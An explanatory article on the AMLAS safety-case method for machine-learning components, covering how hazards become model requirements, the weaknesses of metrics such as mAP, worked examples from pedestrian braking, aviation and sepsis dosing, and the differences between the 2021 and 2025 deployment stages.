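# From a verified machine-learning model to a safe system: the integration stage in AMLAS and related safety-case methods

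## Safety cases for machine learning and the place of integration in them

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York, is a method for arguing that a component built with machine learning (ML) is safe enough to use in a particular system, such as a car or a hospital diagnostic tool. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. The first five take engineers from the system's safety requirements to a trained model that has passed its tests. In the sixth, model deployment, engineers put the model into the system, where acting on its output could injure someone, and argue that the requirements still hold there.

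### Safety cases and how to read one

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. For a car with automatic emergency braking, one hazard is that the car keeps its speed while a pedestrian stands in its path. Another is that it brakes hard when the road ahead is empty and a lorry is close behind. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and then write safety requirements, which state what the system must or must not do to keep the risk acceptable. Reducing the first braking hazard tends to increase the second, because a car set to brake at the faintest sign of a pedestrian will also brake more often for shadows.

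A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The use and environment matter because a car that is safe on town streets by day may not be safe in fog. Safety cases are much older than machine learning in cars. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, name nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards require them. They think the approach suits machine learning because the field has no established safety practice yet, so developers can't just cite the rules they followed and have to explain why the result is safe.

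Safety engineers in many industries draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York devised in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the rules. Each claim, or "goal", is written in a rectangle. Lines run down from it to the smaller claims that support it, and finally to circles, or "solutions", which refer to evidence. A strategy explains how the smaller claims together support the larger one. Context states the conditions under which a claim holds, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

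Written out in words, a small argument for the braking car might run like this:

- Goal G1: The emergency braking system is acceptably safe in its operating environment.
- Context C1: The operating environment is town streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h.
- Strategy S1: Argue over each identified hazard in turn.
- Assumption A1, attached to S1: The hazard analysis has found all credible hazards.
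- Goal G2, supporting G1: The car brakes in time for pedestrians in its path. Solution Sn1: results of track tests with dummies.
- Goal G3, supporting G1: The car does not brake hard on an empty road. Solution Sn2: logs from road trials.

The argument has the correct form but is still easy to attack. If the analysts overlooked a hazard, such as sharp braking while towing a trailer, G1 can be false even when G2 and G3 are true and supported by excellent evidence. A reviewer might also doubt that track tests with dummies provide enough evidence about children on a street. As the Safety-Critical Systems Club points out, drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true. The drawing does help critics see which parts of the argument to challenge.

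A safety-case pattern is an argument of this kind with blanks marked by curly brackets. The top claim of AMLAS reads "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment", and an engineer working on the car would fill the blank with "the object detection component". Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a team will reuse an argument where it doesn't fit.

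### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Suppose the braking car has a camera behind the windscreen that produces a stream of images. A neural network, called the detector, draws a rectangle (a "bounding box") around each object it finds in an image and labels the object, for example as "pedestrian". A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next, keeps a list of the objects around the car and estimates where each is heading. A decision module compares the pedestrian's path with the car's and sends a command to the brakes if the two are about to meet.

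Paterson and colleagues describe a similar chain for a self-driving car, although their worked example concerns stop signs. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in an industry-grade driving simulator, and published a complete AMLAS safety case for its ML component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

In the example car, only the detector contains machine learning, and it is useful to distinguish the ML model, the ML component and the system.

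The ML model is the trained function. Developers start with a set of *n* examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is the correct answer for it, usually supplied by a person. They assume that an unknown function y = f(x) links the two, and they use the examples to find another function, h, that approximates f. A single high-definition image consists of more than six million numbers (1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each), so any set of examples covers only a tiny fraction of the images the camera might produce. The developers therefore need h to work on images outside the training set as well, which ML engineers call generalisation.

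The ML component is the model together with the hardware and software that run it, and the system is the whole car. Slower hardware can make the car less safe even if the model's bounding boxes are just as accurate. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres per second, so if its computer takes half a second longer to process each image than the developers' machine did, the car will be about 7 metres closer to the pedestrian when it brakes.

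A car can also behave safely when the model's output is wrong. For example, when a pedestrian passes behind a parked van, they disappear from a few images and the detector draws no box. Since people don't vanish, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the system can ignore a short gap in the detections of someone it has already found.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS begins after other engineers have done the hazard analysis for the system. The version by Hawkins and colleagues then has the following stages.

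1. Assurance scoping. Engineers take the system's safety requirements, along with descriptions of the system, its environment and the component, and work out which requirements fall to the component. These allocated safety requirements mention no ML metric. One might state that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position.
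2. ML safety requirements. The team restates each allocated requirement as something measurable on the model, and checks that the new wording preserves the intent. For the crossing, one result is that no bounding box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian.
3. Data management. From the ML safety requirements the team derives requirements on the data, then assembles three separate sets: development data for training, internal test data for checking candidate models, and verification data, which the developers never get to see.
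4. Model learning. Developers train candidate models on the development data, check them against the internal test data and select one. They hand on the model, its test results and a log of the decisions they made along the way.
5. Model verification. Testers with sufficient independence from the developers try the model on the verification data, and sometimes add a mathematical proof that it has a certain property. They hand on evidence, requirement by requirement, that the model meets its ML safety requirements.
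6. Model deployment. Engineers install the model on its intended hardware, connect it to the rest of the system and test the result against operating scenarios, which are described sequences of events such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. They hand on the test results and a deployment argument, which claims that the allocated requirements still hold.

At the end of every stage, the engineers also fill in that stage's safety-case pattern, and the completed patterns together form the safety case for the component. The stages are not strictly sequential. If verification shows that the detector fails in low sun, the team may have to go back and collect more images or reconsider the requirement. The process also involves a lot of paperwork. Borg and colleagues count 34 pieces of safety evidence in it, and their safety case was large even though they had deliberately limited SMIRK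 to a minimal set of driving conditions.

### Origins and scope

According to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), Colin Paterson first presented the AMLAS process at a workshop in New York in February 2020, and the guidance followed a year later. The SMIRK safety case appeared in April 2022, and Borg and colleagues believed it to be the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by outsiders. In July of that year, York issued a companion, SACE, for the safety case of a whole autonomous system. Paterson and colleagues published a revised account of AMLAS in a journal in 2025, with the deployment stage rebuilt around a log of developers' assumptions about the target system. Most recently, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) revised SACE in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*.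 They mainly changed the stage on verifying the whole system and still leave ML components to AMLAS.

That division of labour limits an AMLAS safety case to claims about the ML component. Hawkins and colleagues warn against using their guidance without other standards for the surrounding system. Others have to decide how much risk is acceptable and get the system's safety requirements right. The AMLAS argument includes an explicit assumption that those requirements are correct, much like A1 in the example above.

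The method is also mainly for off-line supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples before it goes into use. Paterson and colleagues add that they are primarily concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not generative models such as large language models. One team has nevertheless applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis patients and relies on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) proposes an extension for reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL.

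*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which comes from outside York, objects that AMLAS concentrates on development and does not fully deal with systems that keep learning or adapting in use. It also objects that AMLAS comes with little software support. The first objection seems right, and Paterson and colleagues themselves list continuous assurance through a system's life as future work. The second is only partly fair, because the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) describes a Microsoft Visio add-in that guides users through the stages and carries documents from one to the next, though the university offers it as a prototype.

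### What a verified model leaves open

Stages 2 to 5 examine the model. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly restrict Stage 2 to it, and Paterson and colleagues describe everything before deployment as assurance of the model itself. One reason for working this way is practical, since a team can run a detector on stored images long before there is a car to put it in. The other is a matter of principle, since nobody can measure risk directly on a model. Engineers can count missed pedestrians or measure how far a box is out of place, but whether a miss leads to a collision depends on the car's speed, its brakes, the other sensors and the road. They therefore have to look at the system in Stage 1, to find out what the component must do, and again in Stage 6, to find out whether it does so in the system.

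The stages before integration still depend partly on the wider system. Nobody can write a sensible requirement for the detector in Stage 2 without knowing about the car. The Stage 5 pattern includes a claim that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the platform in the real system, but the 2021 guidance doesn't develop that claim. Some allocated requirements, such as a deadline for producing an answer, can't be fully tested on the model alone because the time depends on the hardware.

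Borg and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that many safety violations do not show up in tests of the model alone. They therefore tested SMIRK in simulated traffic, with the braking included, as well as on sets of images.

After the pedestrian detector passes verification, several other conditions must hold for the hazard to be under control. The requirement it passed must be the right one, so that a detector that meets it allows the car to stop in time. The car's computer must run the same function that the testers examined, and run it fast enough. The tracker, decision module and brakes must stop the car when the detector's bounding boxes are correct. The streets, weather and camera must stay within the conditions that the data represented, or the car must detect that they have changed and respond safely. Even then, the detector will make mistakes. If its requirement permits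 a miss in one image out of twenty, the car must still stop for the pedestrian when those misses occur.

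## How a hazard becomes a requirement on the model

A detector that meets its requirement protects pedestrians only if the requirement is right. If engineers make a mistake when they allocate a requirement to the detector (Stage 1) or restate it in terms of the model's output (Stage 2), the car can still hit someone even if the detector passes every test.

### From the crossing to the bounding box

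The pedestrian example in the AMLAS guidance comes from an earlier paper by researchers at Bosch and York, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts with a requirement on the whole car under study, called "Ego": "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." The requirement would apply equally to a car with no machine learning.

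The team then derived the object detector's share of the work, the 50-metre requirement that AMLAS reuses, which covers pedestrians on or close to the crossing. They defined "close" as within one metre and assumed that anyone that near intends to cross. They added that the detector should miss a pedestrian in no more than one video frame in five and should place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their actual position. The one-in-five figure is based on the camera's rate of 30 frames a second and on the next component in the chain, which ignores changes that last a single frame.

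Hawkins and colleagues turn this into an ML safety requirement that a bounding box be no more than 10% wider or taller than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. If the smallest box is 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, the detector's box may be up to 22 pixels wide and 55 tall.

The rule is only loosely connected to the requirement above it. A detector can satisfy the rule by drawing no boxes, or by drawing a box around only each pedestrian's head. Gauerhof and colleagues had instead applied the 10% limit to the labels in the data, to prevent boxes so large that open road would count as occupied. A companion rule required each box to contain the whole pedestrian.

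In addition to the box rule, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the model should locate a feature to within 5 pixels and detect any person present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose and across the expected range of lighting.

A limit in pixels is easy to test, but it doesn't correspond to any fixed distance on the road. Suppose the camera's image is 1280 pixels wide and covers an angle of 50 degrees, and the camera sits 1.3 metres above a flat road. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, a sideways error of 5 pixels is about 18 centimetres. But if the car judges distance from the point where the pedestrian's feet meet the road, a vertical error of 5 pixels shifts the estimate by 6 to 8 metres. The detector could meet the 5-pixel limit and still exceed the 50-centimetre limit more than tenfold. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between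 what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements its developers work to.

### What assumption A1.1 leaves to others

In Stage 1, engineers determine which safety requirements the ML component must meet. The Stage 1 argument pattern assumes, in A1.1, that the system safety process has identified these requirements correctly. Hawkins and colleagues say the safety case for the whole system should justify this assumption with a full argument and evidence.

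This division makes sense because the right allocation depends on parts of the system that the detector's developers may know little about. If the car also has a radar that finds pedestrians, engineers can set a less strict requirement for the camera. In cancer screening, the requirement on the model depends on how closely a clinician checks its output. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers should allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

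The 50-metre figure is an example of what A1.1 assumes to be correct. Gauerhof and colleagues state that a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop when braking comfortably on a damp road, losing about 20 km/h every second. But at that rate it would stop in three seconds, averaging 30 km/h and covering 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would go in those three seconds if it didn't slow down.

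The discrepancy happens to be on the safe side, since it leaves 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for the car to recognise the pedestrian and start braking. If the figure had been too short, even a complete AMLAS argument could have failed to expose the error, because testers would have tried the detector at the wrong distance and it might well have passed.

Engineers can revisit the allocation later. Hawkins and colleagues require a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs, with any new kind of failure reported back to the engineers responsible for the system. For example, if the detector draws boxes around people on posters, those engineers have to decide whether the car might brake hard for a poster on a bus shelter and what to do about it.

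### How many chances the detector gets

We assume that the example car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), that its brakes take hold half a second after the camera captures an image, and that it then slows by 7 m/s every second, which is hard braking on a dry road.

- Distance covered during the delay: 13.9 × 0.5 ≈ 6.9 metres.
- Distance covered while braking: v²/2a = 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 metres.
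- Total: about 21 metres.

If the pedestrian is in view from 50 metres away, the car can travel another 29 metres before it must react. That takes about 2.1 seconds, so at 10 frames per second the detector has 21 frames in which to find the pedestrian. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 31 metres and the detector has 13 frames. If a child runs out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time, however accurate the detector is.

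Suppose that the detector finds pedestrians in 93% of frames and that the car brakes at the first detection. Whether it stops in time depends on how the misses are distributed. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance of missing the same pedestrian in 21 consecutive frames would be 0.07²¹, less than one in a trillion trillion. But the detector could have the same per-frame accuracy by finding 93% of pedestrians in every frame and the other 7% in none, perhaps because those 7% use wheelchairs and the training images showed no wheelchair users. The car would then fail to brake for seven pedestrians in every hundred.

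Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that fails on one is more likely to fail on the next. Combining several frames helps with scattered misses, but not with a pedestrian the detector misses in every frame.

### Checking the translation

Hawkins and colleagues name two common ways to validate the ML safety requirements against the allocated safety requirements in Stage 2. Domain experts can review the documents, or engineers can simulate a system whose ML component meets the ML safety requirements and observe how it behaves in a set of operating scenarios.

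To simulate the braking car, engineers would need a stand-in detector that misses 7% of frames, and they would have to choose which 7%. The simulated car stops every time if the misses are scattered, but it runs over a few pedestrians if the same number of misses is concentrated on them. The 0.93 requirement permits both patterns, so a careful validation would include concentrated misses. The resulting collisions would show that the requirement needs an additional condition, such as a limit on consecutive misses.

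Paterson and colleagues work through the translation for stop signs. They would begin with the number of missed signs that is acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and then consider how many signs the car meets, how many frames show each one and how far away the car must start to brake. They don't give figures for these steps, but arrive at three allocated requirements:

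- When a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres, the detector shall detect it in its correct location in 95% of frames.
- The probability that it reports a sign where there is none shall be below 1% in each frame.
- It shall place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

In Stage 2 they combine all of these into one number, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. To calculate it, testers vary the confidence threshold above which the detector reports a sign. At each threshold they record the share of real signs that it finds (recall) and the share of its reports that are right (precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of that area over all object classes, though here there is only one. A report counts as right if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. A further requirement is for the same score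 across ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and obscured or damaged signs.

A detector can meet this requirement but fail the allocated ones. If it finds 92% of signs and never raises a false alarm, its average precision is about 0.92. That is above 0.90, but the detector misses the target of 95% of frames.

Location is also a problem, because mAP depends on how much boxes overlap, not on distance in metres. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge this. They propose to justify the threshold by using distances in the development images to show that an overlap poor enough to violate the mAP limit also violates the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument needs the converse, that whatever violates the 1.2-metre limit also fails on mAP. Otherwise a detector that puts signs in the wrong place could still pass. It would be simpler to keep a separate ML requirement for each allocated requirement,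 and Paterson and colleagues caution that a single threshold is rarely enough.

### Metrics as stand-ins for the hazard

A more general objection is that ML metrics count errors, while a hazard depends on what the errors lead to. Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes mAP and similar scores for treating all errors equally, and proposes weighting each error by the effort needed to avoid the resulting collision. *EPSM* (2025) introduces another safety score and reports that, on a dataset of accidents, the score identified dangerous errors that conventional metrics missed. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compared nine detectors and found that gains on conventional benchmarks may not carry over to safety-oriented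 criteria.

Gauerhof and colleagues ran into the difficulty when they assessed an experimental detector against their own requirements. They trained it on JAAD, a public set of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe, and scored it by log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over settings that allow few to many false alarms. The rate was 29.03% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Pedestrians who look small are mostly far away. An adult 50 metres from the camera imagined earlier would be about 47 pixels tall, so the detector was probably weakest around the distance that matters.

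The team couldn't test the limit of one miss in five frames because they lacked the rest of the processing chain. The data were also inadequate, since most images showed pedestrians much closer than 50 metres and none showed fog or a British pelican crossing. The team concluded that a public dataset like JAAD is insufficient for their scenario, but that writing explicit requirements had at least exposed the gaps.

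A better score can also fail to reduce the hazard. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) ran a pedestrian braking system in a driving simulator. A larger detector raised mAP from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late when pedestrians were close. They blame the larger model's slower processing. This is hard to believe, since it took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 2 centimetres in that time. Two other changes had much more effect. Extra training on 1,000 labelled examples of children ended the collisions with children in clear weather. Separately, the team kept the model unchanged but made the car slow gently at 30% confidence and brake fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% of runs to 8% (2 of 25).

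Measurements on a model can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores on recorded data with performance in simulated driving, where the car's actions affect what happens next. Traditional scores, which measure how far a planned path departs from a recorded one, showed no significant correlation with driving quality, but a score that took safety into account had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it. The comparison covered only eight methods, all for planning a path rather than detecting objects. It still suggests that the choice of metric matters a great deal and that a metric built around the hazard can be informative.

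### Working back from the crash

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, call the pedestrian example compelling but object that it provides no general method for getting from a system requirement to a component requirement. Their own method starts with the crash. They define a "hazardous misperception pattern" as a driving scenario together with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. The probability of a crash by that route is then a product:

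P(scenario) × P(error pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

The worked example is a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and relies on a lidar (laser scanner) detector running at 10 frames per second.

1. Physics and simulation show that the shortest interruption of braking that causes a crash lasts 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames.
2. The tracker keeps a car on its list until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row. A crash therefore needs at least 14 misses, in an approach that lasts 55 frames at most.
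3. On test frames with a car ahead, the detector missed that car 5.2% of the time in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, the team used 6.7% and 11.0%.
4. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common the scenes are, this gives roughly 1 in 10,000 approaches.
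5. The team assumes a stopped car at every intersection, an intersection every 500 metres, and a crash whenever the error pattern occurs. The upper bound comes to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

That last figure is a probability per frame, so although it looks small, it amounts to one crash every 5,000 kilometres. The true rate could be much lower, because several of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but the evidence can't rule out a rate that no one would accept.

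Nearly 90% of the bound comes from crowded scenes, which make up about 4% of the data. The detector did no worse in these scenes, but the team had only 67 crowded frames to test it on, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones, so they had to add a wide margin. Testing a few hundred more crowded frames might lower the bound considerably without any change to the detector.

The weak point is the assumption that the detector's errors are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in a thousand had a shape that the detector never recognises, the error pattern would occur in at least one approach in a thousand, which is ten times the calculated bound.

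Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, carries out a similar derivation for aircraft and notes that current aviation guidance doesn't explain how to do it. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment limits the probability of overlooking a sign to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. If the images are independent, the detector can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet this limit. Pai sets the maximum miss rate at 10% to leave a margin.

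This per-frame figure can be traced to a hazard, but it also depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. If the misses all fell on the same signs, the system would overlook one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. A safety case that relies on the 10% figure must therefore also defend the independence assumption.

### Unsafe doses for sepsis patients

Medicine may have no equivalent of a stopping distance from which to derive a requirement. For sepsis, the AI Clinician recommends treatment with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors don't agree on the ideal treatment, so *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) instead defines decisions that the system should avoid. Its four scenarios, drawn from expert opinion and the literature, represent too much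 or too little of each treatment.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 2.5% |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
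| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | 37.4% |

Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has enough fluid. Festor and colleagues admit that it is a poor guide, but the records contained no better measure.

They compared the model's recommendations with clinicians' decisions at 984,269 points in intensive-care records. Clinicians made one of the unsafe decisions 21,489 times (about 2.2% of the total), and the original AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times. The model did significantly better than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in C was not statistically significant.

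The team then changed the model's reward, which originally depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. They added a 30-point penalty, a figure found by trial and error, for every decision that matched one of the scenarios. After retraining, the model made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians. Its estimated overall value fell from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where the clinicians' own decisions score about 0. Some fall was to be expected because the new reward includes the penalties.

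The improvement is real but narrow, because the team trained the model to avoid these four scenarios and then counted the same four in the training data. They did not carry out the deployment stage of AMLAS or assess whether patients would have fared better.

The scenarios are also proxies for harm, as missed frames are for collisions. In scenario A, clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often when patients were less ill, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some did so deliberately. If so, the 53.7% includes some sound medical decisions that the definition counts as hazards.

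The penalty discouraged unsafe doses but did not rule them out, so almost 19,000 remained. Engineers could instead allocate the requirement to ordinary software that checks each recommendation and withholds any that matches a scenario. That would bring the count to zero, but some patients need the exceptional dose, so the clinician would need a way to override the check. For instance, doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose after certain brain haemorrhages.

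## The AMLAS deployment argument, claim by claim

At the start of Stage 6, the engineers have a pedestrian detector that has passed its tests on stored images, and they need to show that it will still work inside the car. York researchers have published two accounts of how to argue this, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues (AMLAS 2021) and the journal article by Paterson and colleagues (AMLAS 2025).

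Both arguments lead to nearly the same top claim, G6.1, that the deployed component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, but they support it very differently. Under AMLAS 2021, engineers test the whole system and argue that it can tolerate the model's errors, whereas under AMLAS 2025 they argue mainly that nothing important has changed since the model passed its tests. Both versions require engineers to repeat the stage whenever they install an updated model.

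### The two versions side by side

AMLAS gives each document (or "artefact") a letter label and each claim a number. Almost every label in Stage 6 changed meaning in 2025.

| Label | AMLAS 2021 | AMLAS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity 15 | Integrate the model | Capture the deployment assumptions |
| Activity 16 | Test the integration | Validate the deployment platform |
| Activity 17 | Fill in the argument pattern | Test the integration |
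| Activity 18 | – | Fill in the argument pattern |
| [DD] | Erroneous behaviour log | Deployment assumptions log |
| [EE] | Operating scenarios | Deployment platform specification |
| [FF] | Integration test results | Deployment validation report |
| [GG] | Blank argument pattern | Integration test plan |
| [HH] | Completed deployment argument | Integration test results |
| [II] | – | Blank argument pattern |
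| [JJ] | – | Completed deployment argument |
| G6.1 | The deployed component satisfies its allocated requirements | The same |
| G6.2 | It does so in all defined operating scenarios (supports G6.1) | Differences in hardware or software do not compromise the requirements (supports G6.1) |
| G6.3 | It does so throughout operation (supports G6.1) | Integration tests show that the deployment is sufficient (supports G6.1) |
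| G6.4 | Test results show that the requirements hold (supports G6.2) | A through-life process will manage violated assumptions (supports G6.1) |
| G6.5 | Simulations represent the real system well enough (supports G6.2) | The tests are sufficient to check the assumptions about the system (supports G6.3) |
| G6.6 | The system's design keeps the requirements satisfied (supports G6.3) | The component passes the integration tests (supports G6.3) |
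| G6.7 | The component's record in operation satisfies the requirements (supports G6.3) | – |
| G6.8 | The system monitors errors and assumptions sufficiently (supports G6.6) | – |
| G6.9 | The system responds to them acceptably (supports G6.6) | – |

Reusing labels can easily cause mistakes. [DD] lists the errors the engineers expect in a safety case that follows AMLAS 2021, but it lists the developers' assumptions about the car in one that follows AMLAS 2025. A reviewer who opens [DD] to find out how the car handles a missed pedestrian may instead find a description of the camera.

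The sources also contain errors. Paterson and colleagues reuse the label [DD] for the deployment hardware specification, where they presumably meant [EE]. In the 2021 guidance, the instructions for filling in the deployment argument list the inputs and output of the Stage 5 verification argument instead, although the process diagram shows the right ones. Engineers can avoid most of this confusion by stating which version they follow and writing out each document's name.

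It isn't obvious which version a newcomer will get. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's current web page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, links to papers on three applications but not to the 2025 article. Its *Download AMLAS* page offers a single PDF, with no version number or date beside it. The user guide that the University of York issued for its Visio tool in May 2022 refers to version 1.1, so there was at least one revision between the two versions compared here. York's brochure of October 2025 still describes system-level testing as part of Stage 6, which suggests that the download keeps the 2021 form of the stage. A team can check the PDF's title page before relying on that.

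### AMLAS 2021: try the system and prepare for errors

In Activity 15, engineers install the detector on the car's computer, connect it to the camera and pass its output to the tracker. They also start the erroneous behaviour log. Hawkins and colleagues want it to cover wrong outputs from the model and wrong inputs to it, whether these come from noise in other components, a complicated environment or a deliberate attack. For the braking car, the entries might include a pedestrian who vanishes behind a van for a few frames, a box drawn around a person on a poster, and an image blurred by rain on the windscreen. The engineers predict these errors from the earlier tests and add to the log as they test the car.

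In Activity 16, the team tests the system by running it through the operating scenarios and comparing its behaviour with the safety requirements. In Activity 17, they use the results to fill in the argument.

G6.2 and the two claims beneath it deal with these tests. The engineers claim that the requirements hold in every defined scenario and cite the test results as evidence (G6.4). If they ran any scenarios in a simulator, they must also show that the simulator resembles the real system closely enough (G6.5).

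G6.3 covers the years after testing, and G6.6, the claim about the car's design, helps support it. For each entry in the erroneous behaviour log, the engineers show that the car would notice the problem (G6.8) and respond acceptably (G6.9). Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector meant only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The light measurement would support G6.8, and the handover would support G6.9.

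Other protections fit this structure of monitoring followed by a response less well. In another of their examples, a car accepts that a pedestrian is present if most frames in a series show one. The car can then tolerate a missed detection in one frame without identifying it as an error. This protection is probably closest to G6.9, because Hawkins and colleagues mention redundancy there.

G6.8 is also very demanding. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the monitoring must identify any behaviour that could violate a safety requirement. A car can detect low light with a cheap sensor. Detecting a missed pedestrian is much harder, because a monitor that recognised every miss would have to detect pedestrians better than the model it monitors.

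The remaining support for G6.3 is G6.7, the claim that the component's observed behaviour in use satisfies the requirements. When a team decides whether to release the car, it has no such observations yet. A shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in the real environment while an established system stays in control, could supply some of the evidence before release. Hawkins and colleagues suggest it as a form of integration testing, though they don't connect it with G6.7. Without a shadow deployment, the team can only commit at release to providing the evidence for G6.7 later.

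Oddly, the 2021 diagram contains no GSN solutions, so no claim in it is linked to evidence. Even the integration test results appear only as context. Anyone who fills in the pattern has to add the links.

### AMLAS 2025: show that nothing important has changed

Paterson and colleagues begin with Activity 15, in which engineers return to the system description from Stage 1 and list every assumption the developers made that could affect safety if it were wrong. The list covers the computer that will run the model, the surrounding system (such as the type of sensor), the software libraries, the inputs the model is likely to receive in use, and the ways of recognising that someone is using the component outside its safe scope. For the braking car, engineers might record that the camera supplies 10 frames per second, that the images are 1280 pixels wide, and that the car drives only by day.

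In Activity 16, engineers compare the real platform with the log and have to show that any differences do no harm. For instance, if the car has a newer version of a software library, they need evidence that it is compatible with the old one. They write this up in the validation report, which is the evidence for G6.2.

This part is a clear improvement. Hawkins and colleagues also tell engineers to check their hardware assumptions, but the 2021 deployment pattern has no hardware claim that the result could support. The validation report can also help support the claim about the test platform, which the 2021 guidance leaves undeveloped in Stage 5.

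For Activity 17, engineers write a test plan that sets out the tests, the expected outcomes and why the tests are enough. They then run the tests on the component in its new setting. The plan supports G6.5 and the results support G6.6.

In the stop-sign example, the car's computer is the one the developers expected, but it needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights at lower precision, which may make the model perform worse. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification activities on the car's computer.

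The remaining claim, G6.4, is that a process lasting the whole life of the system will manage any violated assumption acceptably. Paterson and colleagues have two kinds of monitoring in mind. Online monitoring checks the component against its safety requirements while it runs, and if the component fails to meet them, the wider system has to switch to another component or mode. Offline monitoring looks for broader changes in the environment or the organisation that could make the requirements unsuitable.

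### Where the system tests went

In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the ML component, but in Stage 6 they have engineers test the whole system against the system's safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues place system-level testing and safety assessment outside AMLAS, arguing that any safety-related component needs them, whether or not it contains machine learning.

The change also makes logical sense, because G6.1 is about what the detector must do, whereas a test of the whole car mainly shows whether the car stopped. Suppose the car also has a radar. In a track test, the detector misses the dummy, but the radar finds it and the car stops in time. The car has met its requirement even though the detector has not met its own. In another test, the detector finds the dummy at 50 metres as required, but the car hits the dummy because its brakes are faulty.

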